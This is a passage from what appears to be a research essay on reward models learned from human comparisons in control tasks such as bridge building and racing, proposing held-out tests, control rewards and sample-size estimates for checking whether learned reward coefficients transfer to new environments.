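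It isn't clear how much of this applies to control tasks. A step in an algebra problem is valid or invalid in much the same way at every level of difficulty, so a reward model can score a long solution by checking familiar kinds of steps. In a control task, the value of an action often depends on the size of the task. For example, a wide bridge on a slippery support needs a tower that would waste blocks on a narrow bridge, so a reward learned from comparisons of narrow bridges would discourage building the tower.

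In the racing experiments, learned coefficients carried over to new cars and a second track. This is closer to what an engineer would want to know, but those rewards had only one or two learned coefficients.

### A held-out test for learned coefficients

To test whether learned coefficients carry over, an experimenter would have to choose the features and fit the coefficients before using the test environment. The hand-tuned reward should also be set beforehand. If an engineer is allowed to retune it for the new environment while the learned reward stays fixed, the experiment mostly measures the value of retuning.

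The bridge task would suit this design. The experimenter could collect comparisons on gaps of 1 to 5, then train new agents on gaps of 6 and 7. A separate test could keep the gaps the same and lower the friction, since a failure would be hard to explain if both changed at once.

Each test needs at least four rewards: the learned one, the hand-tuned one, one with only the success and failure terms, and one learned from comparisons in the new environment. If the agent trained on success and failure alone does just as well, the test gives little evidence about the other coefficients. If even the reward learned in the new environment fails, the problem lies in the features, the fitting or the training algorithm rather than the move to a new environment. The experimenter should score the agents on what people want, such as whether the bridge stands and how many blocks it uses, rather than on the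 hand-tuned reward.

The number of separately fitted rewards matters more than the number of agents trained on each. McKinney and colleagues trained 50 new agents per setting using ten rewards, five agents to each, and agents that share a faulty reward will often fail together. If each reward either trains a working agent or doesn't, a comparison needs about 32 rewards in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 90% and 60% at the 5% significance level. El Amrani's run with random pairs took 2 days and 13 hours, so 32 such runs would take about 81 days on one graphics processor.

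A check that takes much less work can catch some failures first. Knox and colleagues tested driving rewards by calculating the returns of three imagined drives, and the same method works for an environment where no agent has trained yet. The experimenter writes down a few trajectories that are clearly good or bad in that environment and checks that the learned reward ranks them correctly. In the example with X and Y, scoring the two routes after the swap is enough to reveal the error.
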